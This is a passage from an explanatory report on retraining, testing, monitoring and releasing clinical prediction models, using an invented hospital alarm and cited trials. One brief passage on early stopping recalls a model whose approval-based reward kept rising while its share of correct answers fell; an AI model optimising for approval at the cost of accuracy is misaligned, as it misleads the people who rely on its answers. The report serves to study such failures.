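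Vaid and colleagues instead excluded patients whose warnings staff had acted on, regardless of outcome. In their retraining scenario, neither this nor a similar remedy (telling the model which patients had received an intervention) restored the lost specificity. The invented hospital shows one way that excluding these patients can fail. Staff there accept 576 alerts and dismiss 904, and 168 of the dismissed alerts are correct. Without the accepted alerts, the recorded risk among alerted patients is 168 out of 904, or 19%, the same wrong figure the hospital gets when it keeps every patient in the data and treatment prevents half of the events. Nurses don't choose at random whom to help, so the patients they leave alone don't represent the others well.

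Leaving out these patients also requires a record of which warnings staff acted on. Most hospitals don't keep one, and without it they might have to discard every alerted patient. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking which patients predictions affect. That is good advice whichever remedy they choose, because nobody can reconstruct the information later.

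A more ambitious approach is prediction under intervention, which models the treatment and requires records of everything that influenced it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a sepsis alarm. Patients whose teams confirmed the alert within three hours had 18.7% lower mortality after adjustment. But teams may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or when the shift is better staffed, and both also affect survival.

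Developers may also mistake successful treatment for drift. Davis and colleagues tracked a model that predicts readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and in the last year of their data, fewer patients appeared to return than it predicted. They note that this could mean better care or a worse model. Liley and colleagues say that telling the two apart usually requires measuring each patient more often.

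The hospital could also change the label. Pou-Prom and colleagues mention proxy labels that would still count a high-risk patient as a positive case even if treatment prevented the event. Ellis and colleagues want models to detect when a patient enters a "risk state", inferred from the whole health record, instead of predicting death. With either approach, a correct alert would not count as an error just because treatment worked. But if the proxy is something staff do, such as starting urgent treatment, every false alert they believe becomes a positive label, and retraining on it reinforces the error. Judgements from reviewers who can't see the alerts are safer.

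### Hiding some of the alerts

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate the score. A slightly different version suits the alarm better: the hospital calculates every score but hides a random tenth of the alerts, which affects 148 patients a year. These patients get the same care as on a ward without an alarm, and about 56 of them (38%) deteriorate. If the alarm prevents half of the events it flags, only 19% of the 1,332 patients whose alerts are shown deteriorate. The hospital learns from this comparison that the score is still right and that the alerts work.

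It can then rebuild an undistorted training set by leaving out the patients whose alerts staff saw, counting each patient with a hidden alert ten times, and counting the 8,520 patients below the threshold once. That gives 560 + 240 = 800 events among 10,000 patients, the total expected if there had been no alarm. The result is noisy because the 560 is scaled up from only 56 events, which gives it a margin of about 120 either way. One year of this data is enough to recalibrate the model but barely enough to refit it.

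Withholding alerts from a hold-out group allows harm that the alerts would have prevented, in this case to about 28 patients a year. If the alarm prevents only a tenth of events, that number falls to about six, but the hospital then has to distinguish an event rate of 38% from one of 34%, which would take nearly ten years at this pace. A hold-out therefore gives the quickest results when the alarm works well, which is also when withholding it does the most harm, and takes far longer when the alarm hardly works. In both cases, the feedback loop does not affect the labels from the hold-out group.

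Staff might learn from the alerts they see and change how they treat patients whose alerts are hidden, which would contaminate the comparison. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* hid kidney injury alerts at random and checked for this. The effect of the alerts did not shrink significantly over time or as clinicians saw more of them, though a small amount of contamination could have gone undetected.

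### Monitoring without being fooled

Even a hospital that never retrains its alarm has to check whether it still works, and an ordinary monitor would report a fall in precision from 38% to 19% as a failure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that the hospital must first define what it wants to measure, which is how often the alerts would be right under a stated treatment. They compare three standards. Precision averaged over all patients is the easiest to explain, but it can stay level while one group does worse. Checking each group separately catches more but needs more data. The strictest standard requires that the model not be overconfident about any kind of patient. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a tiny group or a fault present from the start can set off the monitor.

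A simple approach is to evaluate the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes the alarm hasn't changed. Most of them have low scores, so overall accuracy among them is a poor guide to accuracy among everyone else. Weighting can correct for this in principle, but Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, find it unreliable here. The weights depend on how likely staff are to treat each patient, which changes as staff come to trust the model. And the better the model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated, so a few patients receive most of the weight.

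Their solution is to check calibration among untreated patients separately at each level of the score. This works if treatment depends only on the score, or on other recorded facts that the monitor adjusts for. It can work even when doctors use information that isn't in the records. If they always pick out the sicker patients for treatment, the untreated ones with a score of 20% might deteriorate only 12% of the time. As long as that eight-point gap stays the same, a rise from 12% to 18% still means the true risk at that score has risen by six points. But if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients just as the model gets worse, the two changes can cancel out and the monitor will miss both.

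Each remedy replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption or with some harm:

| Remedy | What has to be true | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out alerted patients without an event | Most of them would have deteriorated without treatment | Risk scores far too high above the old threshold |
| Leave out patients whom staff treated | Staff choose whom to treat regardless of risk | A log of every response, and many lost cases |
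| Model the treatment | The records contain everything that influenced it | Detailed data, and an assumption nobody can check |
| Use a proxy label | The proxy marks real danger | Expert time, or a risk of self-confirming errors |
| Hide a random share of alerts | Hidden alerts don't affect care in some other way | Preventable harm to some patients |
| Monitor untreated patients at each score | Treatment depends on recorded facts, or the bias is constant | Detects faults but doesn't provide labels for treated patients |

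### Is it right to hide an alert?

The case against randomly withholding alerts is that a nearby nurse would not be told about a patient the computer has flagged, and the patient would gain nothing from this and might not know about it. In a randomised trial of a different warning system, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch and covering about 60,000 admissions in 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died with the system and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. At that rate, such a system would save 40 lives a year in a hospital with 10,000 annual admissions, and hiding a tenth of its alerts would lead to four more deaths a year.

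That argument assumes that the hospital knows its alarm works, and often it doesn't. The evidence for CHARTWatch is compatible with no benefit. In one of the kidney alert trials that Ellis and colleagues cite, patients at non-teaching hospitals died more often with the alerts than without them, so hiding an alert there would have been the safer choice. Patients whose alerts are hidden also still get care, since nurses take their vital signs and can call a doctor. And if staff are too busy to answer every alert properly, some patients already go without a proper response, so hiding a few alerts at random may do little extra harm.

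A hold-out can also protect future patients. Without one, the hospital may retrain its alarm into one that ignores people with infections, and would have no reason to suspect this from its records. The numbers from the trial allow a rough test. Hiding a tenth of the alerts gives up a tenth of the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if retraining without those labels would reduce the benefit by more than that. Judging by the estimate from Colacci and colleagues, one update of an alarm like CHARTWatch probably wouldn't, but a long series of updates might.

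This makes a permanent hold-out hard to justify for an alarm that a good trial has shown to save lives. The hospital would do better to retrain the alarm rarely and keep the records from before its launch. A hold-out is much easier to defend when the alarm's benefit is uncertain, particularly if an ethics committee approves the hold-out, patients know about the policy, and it ends once the hospital has the labels it needs for the next update.

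## Testing a new version before and during release

The invented hospital's updated alarm may be better or worse than the one already on the wards. It makes sense to start with tests that can't hurt anyone, and to expose patients to the new version only after it passes them.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Protected test set | Accuracy on cases the developers have never seen | Whether the live data feed works |
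| Subgroups and known hard cases | A large loss hidden by the average, or an old fault that has returned | Small losses in small groups |
| Both versions on the same patients | Small differences, and which patients get a different answer | What staff will do with the answer |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on current patients and live data | Any effect on staff or patients |
| Staged release | Faults in daily use, while they affect few people | Rare harms |
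| Randomised trial | Whether decisions and outcomes improve | Whether the next version will do as well |

A test set is protected if the developers can't see its cases or the candidate's answers to them, which is easiest to ensure if somebody outside the team holds it. Its labels need as much care as training labels. If they come from a ward where staff acted on alerts, the test will penalise a candidate for correctly warning about patients whom staff treated in time to prevent harm. Labels collected while alerts were hidden from staff avoid this problem.

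The list of hard cases should include patients for whom earlier versions were wrong. Developers often train on those patients, so the list also needs similar ones that the developers haven't seen. Subgroups are harder to test. A group with a tenth of the hospital's 800 yearly events has only 80, so a year of data can show the alarm's sensitivity for that group only to within ten percentage points. To detect smaller drops in sensitivity, a hospital has to pool several years of data or work with other hospitals.

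### Approval with a margin

Even if two versions are equally good, the new one will look slightly worse about half the time, by chance. The hospital therefore needs to decide how large a loss it would tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin $\delta$. If $\hat s_0$ and $\hat s_1$ are the measured sensitivities of the old and new versions, and SE is the standard error of the difference, the new version passes when

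$$(\hat s_1 - \hat s_0) - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -\delta.$$

The new version passes only if even a pessimistic reading of the data rules out a loss as large as the margin. This puts the burden of proof on the new version, because a small test gives a large standard error and the version fails. Under the more familiar approach of looking for a statistically significant difference, almost any bad version would show "no significant difference" and pass if the test included few enough patients.

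A good update may lose a little sensitivity while improving on another measure. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call an update acceptable if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose an update loses 2 points of sensitivity, so the alarm misses 16 more patients a year. If staff consider a miss nine times as bad as a needless alert, the update is still worthwhile if it avoids more than 144 needless alerts a year.

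### Why pairing needs fewer patients

To estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 3 points, the hospital needs

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.03^2} \approx 900$$

patients who deteriorate, which is more than a year's worth. Comparing two versions on different patients is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. It would take about 1,800 events for each version, or four and a half years in total.

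Running both versions on the same patients is much quicker, because only events that one version catches and the other misses affect the difference between them. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of events, equally often in each direction, the hospital needs $1.96^2\,d/0.03^2$ events to estimate the difference to within 3 percentage points. A small update might change the answer for 6% of events, which reduces the requirement to about 260 events, or four months' worth. An entirely new model that disagrees with the old one on 20% of events would require about 850.

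Approving a new version takes more data than measuring how it differs from the old one. With 260 events and a margin of 3 points, a version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about half the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 520 events, or eight months of data. Suppose that after 500 events, each version has caught 15 events that the other missed. The measured difference is zero, with an uncertainty of just over 2 points either way, so the new version would pass with a margin of 3 points but not 2.

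Pairing can also reveal errors that don't show up in a summary measure. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had a language model estimate whether intensive care patients would soon need drugs to raise their blood pressure, with and without its previous estimate in the prompt. Including the previous estimate raised the AUC slightly, from 0.574 to 0.582, but made the error larger in 46.7% of assessments and smaller in only 28.8%. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have chosen the prompt that more often made the error larger. The study compared two prompts for one weak model, not two versions of a model, but an update could have the same effect.

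### How small losses add up

After a version passes, it usually becomes the standard for the next one. If each version may lose 2 points of sensitivity against its predecessor, ten approvals can take an alarm from 90% to 70%, even though every version passed its test. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. This worst case is unlikely, because a version that had really lost 2 points would pass only about one time in 40. But versions with smaller losses pass more often, and those losses also add up.

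Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. One of the two simplest compares each candidate with the first version, and the other compares it with the current one. Two others, BAC (bad approval count) and BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios), compare it with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure, and also limit errors over the whole sequence of tests. BAC counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, and keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of an allowance for errors, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. BABR also increases the allowance when a version proves better than the previous best, so developers who deliver real improvements can get later ones approved more easily.

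The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, all with a margin of 5 points. In the first, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated between sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-cases the model does not flag). In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between worsening and improving. In the third, developers refitted the same model to a growing dataset.

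| Policy | Steady decline: final | Improvement, then swings: final | Growing dataset: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

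In the first simulation, comparing each proposed update with the current version led to bio-creep. The policy approved about nine updates, which together lowered sensitivity and specificity by 7 points each. Comparing with the first version prevented this, but it failed in the second simulation, where the first version was so poor that almost any proposal could beat it. The policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the earlier improvement. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

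The drawback of BAC and BABR is that they approve updates more slowly. In the third simulation, they averaged 82.5%, compared with 92.2% for approving everything, though every policy that allowed updates had reached about 95% by the end. Approving everything did well there only because more data kept improving the model.

BAC and BABR also assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated a population in which the better of two versions kept changing, BAC averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

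A hospital that uses such a policy has to keep its old versions working so it can run them on recent patients. At eight months per test, ten approvals would take the hypothetical hospital almost seven years, so bio-creep would be slow there. A company that pools data from many hospitals could approve ten versions in a year.

### Using the same test set again

These policies need new patients for every test. Few hospitals have enough, so developers may be tempted to test every candidate on the same cases, but they learn something about those cases from each result. Suppose they try 50 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current version, and the test mistakes each for an improvement 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Developers who build on whichever candidate passed make the problem worse,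 because they accumulate changes that suit only the test patients.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme scenario in which the first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse, and the test set had only 100 cases. A developer tried 50 times to improve the model by changing the weights of irrelevant features, and kept going in any direction that the test approved. An ordinary test approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

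Their remedy starts by telling the developers only whether a candidate passed, because an exact AUC would reveal much more about the test cases. Pass-or-fail results also make it possible to count every candidate the developers might submit. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates (one after a pass and one after a failure), four possible third candidates, and so on, for a total of 32,767 over 15 tests. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among all of them, which is safe but makes it very hard for a good version to pass.

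Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in three ways. When a candidate passes, most of its share of the permitted error rate goes to later tests. The method also takes into account that successive versions are usually similar, so testing them creates fewer separate chances of error. Finally, developers can commit to an update procedure in advance, and the correction gets smaller the closer their real candidates stay to the ones this procedure would have produced.

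With 800 test cases, 15 tests and a developer who was mostly making real improvements, the Bonferroni correction approved two versions on average. Passing on the error allowance raised this to 4.5, accounting for similarity raised it to 5, and committing to a procedure raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The methods ranked the same way on real intensive care records, although the differences were smaller.

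When a candidate fails under this method, developers learn only that it failed, which doesn't help them fix it. The hospital can give them a second set of cases to examine freely and keep the protected set for the final decision. It also has to replace the protected cases from time to time, because no statistical correction can make old patients resemble new ones.

### Which patients get a different answer

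In the example with 500 events, the two versions had the same sensitivity, but the new one missed 15 patients the old one would have caught. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) propose checking for such changes at every update. They used records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with several long episodes of very high blood sugar, and simulated five rounds of retraining.

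Their simplest check is the flip rate, the share of cases for which two successive versions give different answers. It ranged from 0% to 7%. A second check, self-consistency, measures how often a patient gets the same answer when the model is trained many times on random resamples of the same data. If the answers for a patient are split almost evenly, the next update could easily reverse the prediction.

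Bilionis and colleagues also compare accuracy and stability across groups. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The figures were 4.2% for older children and 1.3% for younger ones. Retraining on all past data gave more stable predictions than retraining on the latest batch alone, and a higher AUC (about 0.65 against 0.61). The researchers conclude that using only the latest batch widens the gaps between groups, but in their results the gaps between male and female patients were slightly smaller with that method.

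Their last proposal is to have the model abstain when a patient is too different from those it was trained on, and leave the case to a clinician. This generally improved performance on the remaining cases, but not for every group. The model also abstained more often for patients from lower-income and less educated households, so they would get less help from it.

An AUC of 0.65 is low, so these flip rates are a poor guide to what to expect from a better model. The checks take few resources and would suit the hospital alarm. A flip can correct an error or introduce one, so the hospital should count the two separately and have a doctor read the charts of patients who lost a correct alert.

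### Running the new version silently

A silent trial can reveal faults in the live data feed that a stored test set can't. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford's hospitals and clinics for five weeks. Whenever a clinician ordered a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All 12 models had a lower AUC on live cases than on past records. The drop ranged from 1 point for calcium to 8 points for sodium, and averaged about 5.

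Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: patients may have changed, some data that seemed available in the research database may not have been available at prediction time, and the two databases may not have matched exactly. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial's results. The computing cost less than $300, although the engineers' time must have cost far more.

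To test an update, the hospital should run both versions on the same live patients and show staff only the old version's output. Comparing the old version's live results with the new version's results on past records could make the new version look 5 points better than it is.

Even then, the comparison is biased towards the new version if the alarm works. Say each version catches 20 events that the other misses, and staff prevent half of the events they are warned about. Staff see only the old version's alerts, so the records show 10 of its 20 events and all 20 of the new version's. The new version appears to catch ten more events, although the two are equally good. If the hospital hides a random share of the old version's alerts, it can use those patients to correct the comparison, but with so few patients the result will be noisy.

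### When users' trust is out of date

A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the new version. People who use a model every day learn where it is reliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose a nurse sees equal numbers of surgical and heart failure patients, and knows that the old alarm works well for surgical patients and poorly for heart failure patients. She follows the alarm for surgical patients and relies on her own judgement, which is right 80% of the time, for heart failure patients.

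| Share of correct decisions | Surgical | Heart failure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Nurse with the old version | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| New version alone | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurse with the new version and her old habits | 88% | 80% | 84% |

The update makes the model 12.5 percentage points more accurate but the nurse's decisions 3.5 points less accurate. She would be right 90% of the time if she learned to follow the new version for both groups, but she may not know that the hospital has changed the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and compatibility in a 2019 paper, which Bilionis and colleagues cite.

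An update can also change what a score means. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had little treatment, a stronger treatment might help. If it learned from patients who had the strongest treatment available, palliative care may be kinder. In their simulations, a single wrong belief about this could make decisions worse than having no model, even when the doctor reasoned perfectly and the model was sound. They didn't study updates, but retraining the alarm could cause the same mistake, because the old score may estimate a patient's risk under the old routine while the new one estimates the risk when staff respond to alerts. A nurse who reads the new score as if it were the old one will do too little.

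The hospital should therefore tell staff when the version changes, which patients it now works better or worse for, and what the score now means. If two candidates are about equally accurate, the one that introduces fewer new errors is better. To check whether the explanation works, the hospital can run a small experiment that gives clinicians the same test cases with either the old or the new version's output. The trials of planted errors and warning signals described earlier detected differences of 8 to 12 points with only 44 and 72 physicians.

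### Staged release

The next step is to release the new version on one or two wards, with the old version ready to restore. This limits the damage from unforeseen faults. The drug-interaction alert that went live by accident appeared in 2,042 patient encounters before the team fixed it. If it had first gone to only one ward in twenty, it would have appeared in about 100.

A first stage without serious harm is only limited evidence that the new version is safe. If the new version seriously harms none of the first 500 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 patients a year across the hospital. Staff on the first wards are also often the most enthusiastic, so the hospital should include at least one ordinary ward in this stage.

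A staged release can double as a randomised trial if the order in which wards get the new version is random. Critical Care Reviews summarises one such "stepped-wedge" trial, run in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. It tested sepsis alerts based on qSOFA, a simple rule that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. All wards began without visible alerts, and groups of wards then switched them on in nine steps. Staff accept this design more easily because every ward eventually gets the alerts. But more wards have the alerts later in the trial, so researchers have to separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes over time, which here included the COVID-19 pandemic.

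### Trials of decisions and outcomes

Only a randomised trial can firmly establish whether patients do better. Early results for deterioration alarms were discouraging. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* describes a trial in which alerts for 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital were randomly either sent to the rapid response team or hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others.

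The most encouraging result comes from a trial in 74 hospital units, published in 2025 and summarised by NEJM Journal Watch. Its preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), describes an alarm that detects when nurses are worried. Its score rises, for example, if a nurse measures a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it every six. The trial randomly assigned which units could see the score. In those units, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent.

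The extra transfers may be how the alarm saved lives, but they may also have caused the analysis to miss some deaths. It counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it excluded deaths that followed an unexpected transfer. The missed deaths probably don't explain the whole difference, but the true reduction could be smaller than 36%.

The trial protocol allowed a new version of the model every three months, because nurses might change how they document once a model was using their notes (Rossetti 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, supplement to the journal article). The team checked the model's performance at the first site before starting at the second, decided that it needed no update, and used version 1.5 throughout. This made the result much easier to interpret, because the trial recorded 446 deaths as first events, and four successive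 versions would have had only about 110 each.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, a language model tool, in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. AI Consult checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

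The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures and could have missed a modest benefit. The clinicians' notes did improve. The odds that experts rated a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, had earlier studied AI Consult in the same network of clinics, and Agweyu and colleagues note that an almost identical tool had reduced diagnostic and treatment errors there. Better notes and fewer errors evidently don't guarantee measurably better outcomes for patients.

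One reason may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice, which a more accurate model would do little to change. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%, and the experts considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4%.

It is less clear whether this model was frozen. Agweyu and colleagues name one version of the tool, AI Consult 2.0, and describe fixed instructions under version control. They say the underlying model was the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began earlier, on 22 April. Either the model changed during the first weeks or the label is imprecise. Hospitals that rent a language model from a company face the same problem, and should record the exact version that produced each answer.

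No hospital can run a trial like these for every update. Suppose an alarm prevents one death per 250 admissions, as in the trial by Rossetti and colleagues, and a new version is 10% more effective. The death rate would fall from 0.55% to 0.51%, and a trial would need about a million patients to detect the difference reliably. Outcome trials are realistic for the first version and for a complete replacement. For smaller updates, the hospital can keep the version tested in the trial as a permanent reference and require every later version to stay within the margin of both that reference and its immediate predecessor.

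## Deciding when to stop

Developers can keep training a model, collecting feedback on it and replacing it indefinitely, even after it passes its tests. The hospital needs to decide when to end a training run or a round of feedback, when to leave a working model alone, and when to take a failing one off the wards. These decisions need different evidence, which is easy to confuse. For example, if a model's predictions stop changing as doctors label more charts, the hospital has good reason to stop labelling. But the predictions may have settled on wrong values, so their stability doesn't justify keeping the model in use.

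### Ending a training run

A neural network makes many passes through its training cases. At first its predictions improve for all patients, but later it starts to memorise the training patients and its predictions for everyone else get worse. With early stopping, developers measure the network's error after each pass on a validation set of cases kept out of both training and the final test. If the error hasn't fallen for, say, five passes, they stop training and keep the version with the lowest error. *Active Learning* (2020) notes that this method is widely used for complex models.

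The test set can't also be the validation set. Of 50 passes, the one with the lowest validation error probably did a little better on those cases by chance, so that error is slightly too low.

Early stopping works fairly well against random mistakes in the labels. Memorising them doesn't help the network predict the validation labels, so the validation error rises. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they are the same in the training and validation sets. If staff transfer healthy patients to intensive care because of false alerts, a network that learns to predict those transfers will have a lower validation error, so developers will keep training it to repeat the mistake.

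Approval ratings cause the same problem. In the earlier example of a drug in pregnancy, harder training reduced the share of correct answers from 80% to 73% and then to 35%. The reward kept rising, so developers who watched only the reward would have continued training.

The validation labels should therefore come from a source that the model couldn't influence. The hospital could reserve 2,000 admissions from before the alarm's launch, about 160 of which ended in deterioration. It could then check the result on recent patients whose alerts it hid from staff. For a language model, experts can score the validation answers with a rubric.

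### Ending a round of feedback

Labels cost money, and so do the errors that more labels might prevent. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, combine the two costs as

$$C = (1-a)\,m\,n + j\,l,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $m$ the cost of a wrong prediction, $n$ the number of predictions it will make in its lifetime, $j$ the number of labels and $l$ the cost of each. In their mammogram example, a radiologist's label costs \$13.60 and a wrong prediction costs \$10,742 on average. A thousand more labels would therefore pay for themselves by preventing two errors among a year's 336,000 mammograms. An advertiser who pays \$1 a label and loses \$20 per error would need the same thousand labels to prevent 50 errors in 2,000 predictions. The mammogram figure counts only the higher insurance payments after a late diagnosis, so including the harm to patients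 would justify even more labels.

The formula doesn't show how much accuracy the next batch of labels will add. Developers usually estimate this from a learning curve, a plot of performance against the number of labels. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes the standard rule of stopping when the gain on a validation set falls below a fixed amount. That gain is hard to measure on a small set. If two successive models disagree on 6% of the 160 true cases in the hospital's validation set, chance alone typically moves the difference in sensitivity by about two percentage points. One flat stretch of the curve is therefore weak evidence that more labels won't help.

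Another rule, called stabilising predictions, needs no labelled validation set. Developers have successive models predict the same unlabelled cases and stop when the models agree almost perfectly. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets, none of them hospital records. In the main experiments, only six rules stopped every time, and four tended to stop while accuracy was still rising fast. Stabilising predictions usually stopped close to where accuracy levelled off, but with neural networks it never stopped on one dataset.

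Other stopping rules are based on theoretical error bounds. *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) describes a rule for Bayesian models that stops labeling when one more label is guaranteed to change the model's error by no more than the label is worth.

All of these rules measure whether more labels of the same kind would change the model. If reviewers consistently make the same mistake, the learning curve still flattens and the predictions still stop changing.

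### What document review teaches

Doctors looking for patients the alarm missed have much the same problem as researchers looking for relevant studies. The researchers read from the top of a list of studies ranked by a model, which learns from their decisions. They want to stop before the end of the list without missing many relevant ones.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated this process on past reviews with a target of finding 95% of the relevant documents.

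| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Statistical test on a random sample of unread documents | 3% | 15% |
| The same test on documents in ranked order | 1% | 17% |

A run of irrelevant documents shows that only a small share of the remaining ones are relevant, but a small share of a large pile can still be many documents. In the invented hospital, only 2.8% of patients without an alert deteriorate, but they make up 30% of all patients who deteriorate. The random sample works better because its test accounts for the size of the pile. The version in the last row did best, but its statistics aren't strictly valid because ranked documents are not a random sample. It assumes that relevant documents are no more common among the unread documents than among those just read. This fails if the model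 ranks a whole type of patient at the bottom.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target of finding every relevant study, and ran 35,000 simulations on five collections. One rule estimated the number of relevant studies from an initial sample and stopped when readers had found that many. It worked in 2% of simulations, stopped too early in 58%, and in the other 40% or so overestimated the number, so readers would never have reached it. Stopping after a fixed share of the collection was no better, because the share people had to read to find everything averaged 3% in one collection and 77% in another.

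Even a random sample misleads if people check it repeatedly and stop at the first good result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) avoids this by fixing the stopping point in advance. Suppose a random audit identifies 50 missed patients, and the hospital doesn't reveal who they are to a team searching for all such patients. If the team stops after finding 40 of the 50, it has only about an even chance of having found at least 80% of all missed patients. To be 95% confident of reaching 80%, it must continue until it has found 45.

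Sometimes the hospital can stop before finding most of the missed patients. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stopped reviews of diagnostic tests when the 95% confidence interval for a test's accuracy lay entirely above or below a required level. For sensitivity, the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence in 92.6% of cases, although readers had found only 42% of the relevant studies on average. For the false positive rate, the conclusions matched in 97% of cases. A hospital that only wants to know whether sensitivity is above 60% could save effort in the same way. But the method recalculates the interval after every relevant study, so the real chance of a wrong conclusion may be higher than 5%.

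A team should write down whichever stopping rule it chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 reviews that let software exclude studies unread did not state their stopping rule.

### No serious errors in 300 cases

A round of feedback can end with an audit of random cases. If the true rate of serious errors is $\pi$, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is $(1-\pi)^{300}$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

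$$\pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 random cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and a common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of cases. At a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, a 1% rate would still affect 100 patients annually.

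The hospital has to define a serious error narrowly. The alarm misses 240 patients a year, so a random sample of 300 admissions should include about seven misses, and the audit would almost never pass if every miss counted as a serious error. A better definition is a case where the alarm stayed silent even though the chart already showed a life-threatening reading and nobody was treating the patient.

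The bound also depends on how many of the errors reviewers find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials that report no harm. If reviewers notice half of the serious errors, a clean audit shows only that the true rate is below about 2%.

The calculation is invalid if the model chooses which cases are reviewed. Suppose the alarm makes a serious error with 3% of patients, all of a type that it confidently rates as safe. If it selects the 300 cases it is least certain about, reviewers may see none of these patients. A random sample of 300 would contain about nine of them, and the chance that it would contain none is about one in 9,000.

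Repeating an audit on new samples until one passes also makes the result unreliable. At a true rate of 1%, a single audit has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. After a failed audit, the hospital should find and fix the cause, then plan the next audit with a stricter limit.

### When users agree with the model

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) advises teams that can't afford an independent test set to stop collecting feedback when experts no longer correct the model. The paper describes a project to train software to analyse the grammar of medieval Latin, in which the share of words the annotator changed levelled off at about the same point as the software's measured accuracy.

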